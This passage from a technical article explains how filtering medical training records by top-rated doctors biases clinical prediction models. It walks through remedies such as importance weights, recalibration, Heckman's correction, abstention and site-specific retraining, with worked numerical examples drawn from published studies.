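An AUROC near 0.5 means that the classifier can't distinguish the populations using the records. An AUROC of 0.9 means that they differ a lot, and the characteristics the classifier relies on indicate how. A high AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that the clinical model will fail, because the populations might differ mainly in something harmless, such as the format of a laboratory code.

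The classifier also helps find target patients with no counterpart in the training data. If it gives a 99% probability that a frail 85-year-old with failing kidneys comes from the target population, the filtered records probably contain almost no patients like this. The developer should count and describe the unmatched target patients, because the original tests, even after adjustment, cannot show how well the model will perform on them.

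### Importance weights

If every kind of target patient appears in the training data, the developer can estimate the model's error in the target population without knowing any outcomes there. The developer tests the model on the top-rated doctors' patients, then weights the results so that each kind of patient counts in proportion to its share of the target population.

Write p(x) for the share of patients of kind x in the filtered records, q(x) for their share in the target population, and e(x) for the model's error on them. Then

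target error = Σ q(x) × e(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × e(x)

The second step only multiplies and divides by p(x). But it turns the target error into an average over patients the developer already has, with each patient multiplied by the importance weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Suppose 60% of the patients in the filtered records are severely ill and 40% are mildly ill, compared with 20% and 80% in the target population. Suppose also that the model is wrong on 10% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones.

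| | Share of the records | Share of the target population | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 60% | 20% | 1/3 | 10% |
| Mild | 40% | 80% | 2 | 20% |

An ordinary test gives an error of 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%. In the target population the error is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%. The weights recover this figure from the filtered records alone:

0.6 × 1/3 × 10% + 0.4 × 2 × 20% = 2% + 16% = 18%

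With dozens of characteristics, there are too many kinds of patient to count the share of each, but the classifier can supply the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of patients from each population and gives a patient a probability c of coming from the target population, that patient's weight is c/(1 − c). In the example, the classifier would give severe patients a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, so their weight would be 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. It would give mild patients a probability of 2/3, so their weight would be 2.

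Weighting makes the estimate noisier because a few patients count for a lot. The design effect measures how much:

design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

Dividing the number of records, n, by the design effect gives the number of unweighted records that would be equally informative. In the example, the design effect is 1.67, so 1,000 weighted records are as informative as 600 unweighted ones. If instead a group made up 1% of the records and 30% of the target population, each of its patients would have a weight of 30, and 1,000 weighted records would be only as informative as about 105 unweighted ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a cautious user treat the weights as unstable if the design effect is well above 10.

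The method also assumes that the model is equally accurate on patients of the same kind in both populations. Suppose other doctors treat mild cases less well, and the model's error on their mild patients is therefore 25%. The true target error is then 22%, but the weighted estimate is still 18%.

### When only some outcomes are recorded

A hospital often doesn't know what happened to some target patients, because they moved away or nobody ordered the test that would settle the diagnosis. Scoring the model only on patients with known outcomes can mislead for the same reasons as training on selected records. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, distinguish outcomes recorded completely at random, "at random" (whether the outcome is recorded depends only on characteristics in the record) and "not at random" (it depends on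 the outcome itself, for example because the hospital never learns of deaths at home).

Corbin and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients and a perfectly calibrated model, then hid some of the outcomes in five ways. In one, outcomes were more likely to be known for patients whose outcomes were hard to predict, and in another, for patients whose outcomes were easy to predict.

| Outcomes recorded | AUROC | Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy | Correct alarms | AUPRC | Calibration appears |
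|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (the truth) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 | Correct |
| A random half | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Correct |
| Mostly easy cases | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | Correct |
| Patients without the disease, twice as often | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.73 | Too high |
| Patients with the disease, twice as often | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 | Too low |

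(Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy share a column because they happened to be equal at the threshold the team used. Accuracy would normally change in the last two rows.)

Testing a model only on top-rated doctors' patients can distort its measured accuracy in the same way. The test will underestimate the model's AUROC if colleagues send those doctors their most puzzling cases, and overestimate it if the doctors see many clear-cut cases. If the doctors rank highly because few of their patients died, calibration will fail, and the test may not reveal it. Corbin and colleagues kept their model fixed, but they note that a model trained on the selected outcomes may appear well calibrated on them and still be wrong about everyone else.

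Weights can correct the scores here too. If pᵢ is the probability that patient i's outcome is recorded, and mᵢ is the model's score on that patient, then

corrected score = Σ(mᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ)

A patient with a one-in-four chance of having a recorded outcome counts four times, once for themselves and three times for similar patients whose outcomes are missing. This weighting recovered the true values in all five simulations, but Corbin and colleagues knew the probabilities because they had set them. In practice, a developer must estimate the probabilities, and can't do so from the recorded data alone when they depend on the outcome itself.

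A hospital can avoid the guesswork by selecting at random the patients whose outcomes it will learn. Corbin and colleagues trained models to predict the results of three common blood tests and simulated alerts that advised doctors not to order tests with predictable results. When doctors followed the alerts, the easiest cases disappeared from the data and the models' AUROC appeared up to 20% lower than it was, which might have led a hospital to withdraw a working tool. Withholding a random 5% of the alerts and counting each of those patients 20 times recovered the true AUROC. Similarly, a team that can telephone only 200 of its missing patients should choose them at random, though some may not answer.

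### A worst-case estimate from summary statistics

A developer who wants to use a model across a country may have no individual medical records from most of it. A census can provide the joint distribution of a few characteristics, such as age and income, and health surveys can provide averages for others. Liu and colleagues designed their method for this situation. It calculates an upper bound that the model's average loss in the target population should not exceed.

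Let S = 1 for patients in the training data. V stands for the causes of selection whose distribution in the target population is known, such as age and income. Z stands for the other causes of selection, such as disability, for which only the mean and variance are known. X is the information the model uses and Y is the outcome. Then

target loss ≤ average over the training population of [w(V) × φ × loss]

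The loss is the penalty for the model's prediction on each patient. The first factor is the importance weight for the known causes:

w(V) = p(V) / p(V | S = 1)

The second factor allows for the causes that are only partly known:

φ = max over z of p(X, Y | V, Z = z, S = 1) / p(X, Y | V, S = 1)

φ is how common a kind of case would be if every patient had the value of Z that makes it most common, divided by how common it is in the records. Suppose age and income already match, so w(V) = 1, and insurance is the only other cause of selection. The model's only mistake is missing infections in patients without a fever. These cases make up 10% of insured patients and 30% of uninsured ones, and 90% of the records are of insured patients. The model's error in the records is therefore 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. For the missed infections, φ is 30/12 = 2.5, so the bound is 12% × 2.5 = 30%, which is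 the error the model would make if nobody in the target population had insurance.

The proof follows the same reasoning. The target loss is a weighted average over the training population, with weights that depend partly on how Z is distributed in the target population. That distribution is unknown, but an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so replacing the average with the maximum gives an upper bound on the target loss.

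The bound requires three assumptions. First, among patients with the same V and Z, selection must be unrelated to X and Y. Second, every kind of patient in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the records. Third, the loss can't be negative, which is true of the usual measures. The developer must also identify Z. To do this, Liu and colleagues look for weights that make the averages in the records match those in the target population, and see which characteristics the weights need to depend on.

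The researchers first tested the method where they knew the answer. They simulated selection in invented data and in the records of 255,612 participants in All of Us, a large American health research programme. They measured error using log loss, on which a model that always answers 50% scores 0.69.

| | Invented data | All of Us |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the new bound held | 90% | 97% |
| Tasks where the next best method's estimate was high enough | 50% | 82% |
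| Average amount by which the new bound exceeded the true loss | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In All of Us, the bound exceeded the true loss by no more than 0.17 in 95% of cases. This makes it useful but imprecise, since Liu and colleagues chose tasks in which selection raised the loss by at least 0.03, and the average excess was twice that minimum. The rival methods were closer on average, typically only 0.01 too low in All of Us, but underestimating the loss is more dangerous than overestimating it. The new bound can also be too low when selection is strong or the sample is small.

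The third test used real selection. Liu and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-IV, which holds records of more than 200,000 patients at one Boston hospital, and treated All of Us as the target population. They could check the bound against the true loss for high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, where it came close and did much better than the rival methods. For death within eight hours, the method predicted that the model would do worse outside the hospital, which is plausible but unconfirmed because All of Us had no matching data. Only two tasks could be checked, and All of Us represents the country imperfectly, since the team had to drop more than half of its 628,664 participants, mainly because of missing information.

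The first assumption is a particular problem when records are filtered by doctor. If top-rated doctors save patients who would die under other doctors, then two identical patients have different outcomes depending on whether they were selected, and the bound can be too low. Ranking doctors by mortality also breaks the assumption, because selection then depends on the outcome. The method is better suited to differences in which patients reach a hospital than in which doctors treat them there.

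### Selection that no check can find

Liu and colleagues offer tests that can detect when their assumptions are badly wrong, but point out that nobody can prove them from such limited data. The same applies to the classifier and the importance weights, because all of these methods use only recorded data.

Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients who have a relative to look after them and 20% of those who live alone, and the records don't mention relatives. Because relatives often push for a referral, 90% of the top-rated doctors' patients have a relative to look after them, compared with half of the target population. The model's error is 11% in the filtered records and 15% in the target population. If the filtered and target patients match on everything in the records, the standardised differences will all be 0, the classifier's AUROC will be 0.5 and every weight will be 1, so the weighted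 estimate of the target error will be 11% instead of 15%.

Outcomes from the target patients would show that the model is less accurate for them, but not why. A silent trial in ordinary clinics would therefore catch a problem that no comparison of patients' characteristics could. But it would cover only people who come to a clinic. To learn how well a phone adviser works for herders in Qinghai who never see a doctor, someone would have to visit a sample of them and diagnose them.

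## Correcting for the selection

If a model is less accurate for other doctors' patients, the right correction depends on the cause and on what data the developer can get. A developer who filtered by doctor usually still has the excluded records, so the simplest correction is to put them back and give the top-rated doctors' records more weight in training. Developers who have only the top-rated doctors' records, or who don't know what happened to other doctors' patients, need more demanding methods.

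### Weighting doctors by skill

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, keep every clinician's records and give each record the weight

weight = exp(β × κ)

Here κ is the clinician's skill score, inferred from patients' outcomes, and β controls how much the score affects a record's weight. If β is 0, all records count equally. As β grows, the model comes to copy only the highest-scoring clinician, so filtering is the extreme case of weighting.

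The team tested this on simulated patients with high blood pressure or type 2 diabetes. Half the patients had clinicians who were slow to increase treatment, 30% had quicker ones, and 20% had quicker ones who also contacted patients between visits. A program then learned from the clinicians' decisions which actions to recommend, with a reward when patients did well.

| Simulated policy | Diabetes patients who reached control |
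|---|---|
| The clinicians themselves | 27% |
| Unweighted records, reward for partial progress | 16% |
| Weighted records, reward for partial progress | 17% |
| Weighted records, reward for the final result only | 42% |

The 42% is weaker support for weighting than it looks, because that version also used a different reward. The team did not report an unweighted version with the same reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the weights. With the reward for partial progress, weighting made almost no difference. The weights also differed so much between groups that they worked almost like a filter. With β at 2.5 and scores of 0.83 for the best group and −1.41 for the weakest, a diabetes record from the best group counted about 270 times as much as one from the weakest.

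The simulation's scores were precise because it had hundreds of patients for each kind of clinician. Real doctors have fewer comparable patients, and Singh and colleagues warn that a large β combined with noisy scores would make the model copy clinicians who were merely lucky. They suggest using a smaller β where a score is uncertain, which has much the same effect as shrinking the score. A developer can check for this problem by testing whether the doctors with the largest weights still have better than average results in a later period. If they don't, their large weights were due to luck.

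A doctor may also be reliable in one field and not in another. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each doctor separately in each clinical area. In its hypothetical example, software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that helps keep people with heart failure out of hospital, to 50 primary care doctors. Thirty-five decline because they aren't confident about starting the drug themselves. If the software counted every doctor equally, it would treat the recommendation as bad and stop making it. The team has not yet published results from this method.

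As with a filter, the weights also favour the kinds of patients that the better doctors see.

### Having top-rated doctors label ordinary patients

A developer can separate the quality of doctors' decisions from the kind of patients they see by giving top-rated doctors a random sample of records from the target population and asking what they would do for each patient. The training data then contain top-rated doctors' judgements about the patients the model is meant to serve.

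*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) did something similar with photographs of the retina. The 126,522 training images came from people screened for diabetic eye disease, and 54 eye doctors, some still in their last year of training, graded them on a five-point scale. The doctors graded images the project assigned to them instead of images of their own patients, so a doctor's skill was not tied to which patients sought out that doctor. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55% of the time, and a doctor who graded an image twice gave it the same grade 71% of the time.

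The team compared three ways of using the grades, and tested each on 3,547 images that three retina specialists had discussed until they agreed:

| Training method | Images graded wrongly |
|---|---|
| Learn the average of the doctors' grades | 23.83% |
| Learn to predict each doctor's grade, then average the predictions | 21.86% |
| The same, with more weight on the more useful doctors | 20.58% |

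Weighting the doctors' grades helped, but learning each doctor's habits separately helped more. Doctors whose mistakes differed from everyone else's also received higher weights, because their opinions added new information. The experiment did not include a model trained only on the best doctors' grades, so it doesn't show whether weighting works better than filtering.

Ordinary doctors' labels can be useful even when many are wrong, as long as the errors are random. In a separate test on handwritten digits, Guan and colleagues replaced half of the training labels with wrong ones, and the model's error rose only from 1.01% to 2.29%. Random mistakes largely cancel out. But if most doctors overlook depression in older patients, adding more of their labels only repeats that shared mistake, and a top doctor's label is far more useful.

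Such labels are expensive. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that medical data are sensitive, qualified labellers are scarce, and getting several opinions on each case often requires a costly panel. It proposes using past decisions to estimate how consistently experts would judge a case, even if only one expert saw it. A developer could then use the panel only for cases on which experts would probably disagree.

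Expert labelling works less well for charts than for retinal photographs, because a photograph contains nearly everything a doctor needs to grade it, while a chart omits much of what a doctor notices in the room. If the labellers often reply that they would have to examine the patient, the records are not detailed enough for expert labelling. The method also suits models that imitate doctors' decisions much better than models that predict outcomes, because an expert can say which drug to prescribe but not whether the patient would have died.

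### Recalibrating on target patients

If a model ranks patients well but predicts the wrong level of risk, the developer can correct its predictions without retraining it. The usual formula works on the logarithm of the odds:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

The simplest version sets b to 1 and changes only a, the intercept. If the filter removed half of all deaths, for example, setting a to 0.69 doubles the odds and corrects the predictions. Changing b, the slope, spreads the predictions out or draws them together, which helps when high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

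The developer can set the intercept with little data, by choosing the value that makes the average prediction match the death rate in the target population. Estimating a slope requires individual patients' outcomes.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, recalibrated an older model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy, using 580 lung cancer patients. The original model greatly underestimated the risk. Correcting the intercept alone fixed the average but left the predictions too spread out. Correcting both gave approximately

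new log odds = 1.80 + 0.62 × old log odds

A predicted risk of 1% rose to 26%, and a predicted risk of 5% rose to 50%. The AUROC stayed at 0.63 because the patient who had been at 5% still ranked above the patient who had been at 1%.

Recalibration can't fix a model that ranks patients in the wrong order. Suppose a pneumonia model trained in hospitals that send people with asthma straight to intensive care predicts a 5% risk for a patient with asthma and 10% for one without. At a hospital with no intensive care unit, the true risks might be 15% and 10%. Recalibrating with any positive slope still gives the patient with asthma the lower risk. A negative slope would swap the two but also reverse the order of all the other patients. The developer has to re-estimate how much asthma contributes to the risk. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using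 clustered data*, a guideline for studies that span several hospitals or datasets, says that researchers may need to re-estimate individual effects when these differ between populations.

The gain from re-estimating a model can be small. *Effect of model updating strategies on the performance of prevalent diabetes risk prediction models*, a South African study of models that detect diabetes, reports that re-estimating raised one model's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.62, well within the margin of error.

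A corrected model can also drift. Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in-hospital child mortality*, adjusted a model from Malawi that predicts death in children with pneumonia, using 30,343 children admitted to 20 Kenyan hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Before the correction, the actual odds of death were more than twice what the model predicted. Afterwards the predicted odds were about right, but among 20,326 children admitted over the next three years they were again too low, by about 13%. The later children were sicker, with 24% having a severe lack of oxygen, compared with 13% of the earlier group.

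A correction made for one hospital may not suit another. Chen and colleagues built a new model on their 580 patients and tested it on 100 patients at another centre. The model ranked the new patients by risk about as well as the original ones (AUROC 0.72 compared with 0.71), but its predicted odds were nearly three times too high. That figure is rough because the new group had only 25 cases of lung inflammation.

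If the average predicted risk is right overall after recalibration but too high for one group and too low for another, the model needs more than a new intercept and slope.

### Training with importance weights

Developers need at least an overall outcome rate from the target population to recalibrate a model, but they need only the target patients' characteristics to compute importance weights. They can use these weights in training as well as in estimating the model's error, so that patients who are underrepresented in the filtered records count for more.

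Weighting reduces the effective sample size, the number of unweighted records that would be equally informative. In the earlier example, with weights of 1/3 for severely ill patients and 2 for mildly ill ones, 1,000 records had an effective sample size of only 600.

*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) points out that any unequal weighting reduces the effective sample size. Weights for doctors' skill also have this effect. If a fifth of 1,000 records come from top-rated doctors and count three times as much as the rest, the effective sample size is about 754.

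Correcting for many characteristics at once can greatly shrink the effective sample. If correcting for severity alone reduces it to 60% of its size, and four other unrelated characteristics each do the same, only 0.6⁵, or 8%, remains, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 78. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) proves that adding a characteristic can never increase the effective share of the records. It also shows that a standard limit on how far a model's error in the target population can exceed its weighted training error grows as 1/√share. Going from 60% to 8% almost triples that limit. The paper recommends reducing the number of characteristics before weighting. But leaving out one that affects both selection and the outcome brings the bias back, so the developer must choose carefully.

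Softer weights are another compromise. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. At 0 every record counts equally, and at 1 the correction is complete. In the example, a λ of 0.5 changes the weights from 1/3 and 2 to about 0.58 and 1.41. The effective sample size rises from 600 to 832, but severely ill patients now make up 38% of the weighted data instead of the intended 20%. The best λ depends on how different the populations are and how noisy the data are, so the method trains a model at each of several values and averages the models.

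Their theory also shows that weights are unnecessary if the model can represent the true pattern exactly, because ordinary training already tends towards the right answer and weights only add noise. Weights help when the model is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, because they make it fit best where most of the target patients are.

Weighting fails when a kind of patient is missing, because there are no records to weight. This problem does not show up in the effective sample size. Suppose a tenth of the target population is over 80, and the 1,000 filtered records include nobody over 80 but match the rest of the population. All the weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is the full 1,000, even though the model has learned nothing about people over 80. *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects* (2023) therefore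 requires every combination of characteristics in the target population to exist in the sample, and recommends checking possible samples against the target population in advance.

Developers can also calculate an effective sample size for each patient, as *Effective sample size* (2023) proposes. This is roughly the number of patients just like that one who would give an equally certain prediction. A low number for frail patients with failing kidneys would mean that the training data barely covered them.

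### Heckman's correction

Importance weights work only if selection depends on recorded characteristics. The economist James Heckman developed a method for cases where something unrecorded affects both who enters the data and how they fare. For instance, a family doctor may refer a patient to a famous specialist because the patient looks sicker than her test results suggest.

The method needs the characteristics of everyone, including those left out, but outcomes only for the patients in the records. It has two steps:

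1. Estimate each patient's chance of selection from their characteristics, Z. The standard model is Φ(γZ), where Φ converts a score into a probability using the bell curve.
2. Among the selected patients, fit the outcome with one extra term: expected outcome = βX + c × m, where m = φ(γZ) / Φ(γZ) and φ is the height of the bell curve.

The extra term m measures how surprising a patient's selection was. It is 0.20 for a patient who had a 90% chance of selection and 1.75 for one who had a 10% chance, because something unrecorded probably brought the second patient in. The coefficient c measures how strongly such unrecorded reasons affect the outcome. If the outcome is days in hospital and c is 2, these reasons add about 0.4 days to the first patient's expected stay and 3.5 days to the second's. To predict for the target population, the developer drops the extra term and uses βX, which excludes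 the effect of the unrecorded reasons.

The correction works reliably only if Z, the set of variables used to predict selection, includes at least one that changes the chance of selection but has no other connection to the outcome. Medical records seldom contain one. People who live far from the specialist's clinic are less likely to go, but they may also wait longer before seeing any doctor and arrive sicker, in which case distance affects the outcome too. The duty roster is a better candidate if it decides who sees the top-rated doctor and the rest of the hospital works equally well on every shift.

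Without such a variable, m is often almost a linear combination of the characteristics already in the model, so their effects can't be separated using the data. The warning signs are a very uncertain estimate of c and predictions that change widely when the developer slightly changes the selection model.

Chauhan and colleagues note that the method applies only to linear regression, which predicts quantities such as length of stay, so it does not directly suit a neural network that predicts death. The method also corrects for who the patients were but not for how well their doctors treated them, so even with a perfect roster variable, the model would still predict outcomes under a top-rated doctor's care.

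### Making no prediction for unfamiliar patients

All the methods so far try to make the model work for everyone. Chauhan and colleagues propose that it make predictions only for patients like those in the training data, and that clinicians handle the rest without it. They designed two versions:

- T-Net uses two separate neural networks. One learns from all patients, kept and left out, to predict whether a patient's record would have been kept. The other learns from the kept patients alone to predict the outcome.
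- MT-Net is a single network whose first layers feed both predictions, so what it learns about selection can also help it predict outcomes.

In both versions, the selection part first predicts whether a new patient's record would have been kept. If so, the program gives a prediction for the patient. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a clinician. Neither version needs outcomes for the patients left out. MT-Net did better with small datasets because it could learn about outcomes and selection together.

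The team tested both on synthetic data and on two real datasets from which they deliberately removed patients. One dataset contained 20,352 people tested for COVID-19 in Mexico, and the other contained 70,692 Americans from a health survey that recorded diabetes. The team left out between 5% and 40% of the patients and repeated each test ten times. The benchmark was an ordinary model tested only on patients like those it had trained on.

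Ignoring the selection lowered the average AUROC by about 2% for COVID-19 and 3% for diabetes. T-Net stayed within 0.002 of the benchmark for COVID-19 and 0.005 for diabetes. Standard corrections were much less reliable, and some did worse than no correction. One that hides from the model whether a patient was selected differed from the benchmark by up to 0.166 for COVID-19, and one based on importance weights differed by up to 0.080 for diabetes.

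These figures overstate the new method's advantage. T-Net uses the same outcome network as the model that ignores selection, so its prediction for any given patient is no better than that model's. Its score is higher because the test leaves out the patients T-Net refers to clinicians, while the standard corrections had to make predictions for everyone. A fair comparison would also report how many patients got no prediction and let the other methods skip the same number.

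The method is useful if its selection network can recognise unfamiliar patients. In the two real datasets, the network's AUROC was within 1% to 3% of perfect, but the team had created the selection from recorded characteristics. If a top-rated doctor's patients differ in ways that aren't in the records, the network can't detect the difference.

Filtering records by doctor can also make a program refer every patient to a clinician. Suppose a developer keeps one doctor in five and all the doctors see similar patients. Each patient then has only a 20% chance of being in the training data, so a program that requires a chance above 50% would refer them all. Training the selection network on equal numbers of target patients and training patients avoids this.

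The signs of failure are too many referrals, or referrals concentrated in one group. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could worsen inequality if the patients it leaves out are already disadvantaged, but argue that care from a clinician is better than a harmful prediction. That argument is persuasive in a hospital, where a clinician is nearby, but less so for a herder in Qinghai who uses a phone app, because a referral may mean a day's travel by motorbike.

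They also advise anyone considering a correction to train an uncorrected model for comparison. If that model does at least as well on the target population as on the selected patients, the selection probably did no harm, and correcting for it could make the model worse.

### Retraining at each site

The most demanding remedy is to train the model again on the patients it will serve. K Health did this with part of the software it uses in its virtual clinic. Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care*, describe how the company had first trained the software on outside records. In November 2022 it retrained the part that diagnoses six conditions in women on data from its own clinic. The team then measured how often the clinician's diagnosis appeared on the software's list:

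| Condition | Before | After | Cases after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder infection | 99.0% | 99.4% | 12,209 |
| Bacterial vaginosis | 78.6% | 95.2% | 2,733 |
| Vaginal yeast infection | 94.8% | 97.5% | 2,596 |
| Vulvovaginitis (inflammation of the vulva and vagina) | 96.3% | 79.8% | 440 |
| Kidney infection | 90.0% | 97.1% | 349 |
| Genital herpes | 97.3% | 97.7% | 310 |
| Average, weighted by cases | 96.6% | 98.0% | 18,637 |

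The average improved even though the software became much worse at matching diagnoses of vulvovaginitis. Those cases made up only 2% of the total, so they barely affected the average. Zeltzer and colleagues suggest that a changed definition may explain the drop. The old category covered vaginal conditions in general, while the new one excluded yeast infections and bacterial vaginosis. Whatever the cause, a developer who retrains the software should check every condition separately.

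The table measures agreement with clinicians who had seen the software's list, not whether the diagnosis was right. This difference matters especially for an imitation model trained on top-rated doctors' decisions. If a developer retrains it on every doctor's decisions at a new site, it will adapt to local patients and equipment but also learn local doctors' mistakes, and the benefit of selecting top-rated doctors may disappear. Using labels from top-rated doctors on local patients would avoid this. An outcome model doesn't have this problem because it learns from what happened to the patients.

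In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues that many models should be local from the start. Shah says models based only on biology should work everywhere, but others also depend on how each hospital admits, tests and discharges patients. Shah would therefore be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai. Shah wants hospitals to share "recipes", the steps for training and testing a model, instead of the finished model. Shah thinks vendors prefer a general model partly because they can build it once and sell it many times.

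The distinction helps with filtered records. A drug should affect blood pressure in much the same way for a famous doctor's patients as for anyone else's, but how soon patients get a scan will differ. Most clinical models combine both kinds of relationship, and Shah classes predictions of sepsis and death as dependent on the hospital.

A strong objection to training local models is that small clinics don't have enough patients. Ogero and colleagues calculated that recalibrating the Malawian pneumonia model required data from at least 1,619 children. Their 20 hospitals together admitted 50,669 suitable children in eight years, or about 320 per hospital each year, so an average hospital would need about five years to collect enough data from its own patients. Training a new model would take far longer, and the patients might have changed by then. The clinics least able to train a local model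 are also often the ones whose patients differ most from a famous specialist's.

Similar hospitals can pool their records, as the Kenyan hospitals did. A clinic can also start with a model trained on a broad population and adjust only its intercept, which needs the least local data. K Health has since moved towards combining general and local training. According to Google DeepMind's *K Health enhances its AI physician by fine-tuning Gemma 3*, the company now adapts one of Google's general language models with clinical data.

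### Which remedy fits which distortion

Several distortions can occur together, so a developer may need more than one of these remedies.

| Distortion | Remedies that can fix it | Remedies that won't |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking reflects luck | Rank on a separate period; give less weight to uncertain scores | Steeper weights for top-scoring doctors |
| The mix of patients differs, but every kind is present | Importance weights, or a more flexible model | A new intercept alone |
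| A kind of patient is missing | Collect their records; make no predictions for them until then | Importance weights |
| Top-rated doctors' better care lowers recorded risks | Predict the risk under a stated treatment; recalibrate or retrain on target patients | Importance weights; Heckman's correction |
| Deaths are missing at the same rate for all patients | A new intercept based on the true death rate | More records from the same doctors |
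| Deaths are missing more often in some groups | Recover the missing deaths; retrain on target patients | A new intercept alone |
| Unrecorded reasons affect both selection and the outcome | Outcomes from target patients; Heckman's correction, if a suitable variable exists | Importance weights |
| Test orders mean something different elsewhere | Leave out ordering patterns; retrain at each site | A new intercept and slope |
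| Copied advice depends on equipment or drugs that other clinics lack | Top-rated doctors' labels on local patients, made with local resources in mind | Recalibration |
| Few examples of recovery from late or wrong treatment | Keep all doctors' records and give the better ones more weight | More records from the same doctors |
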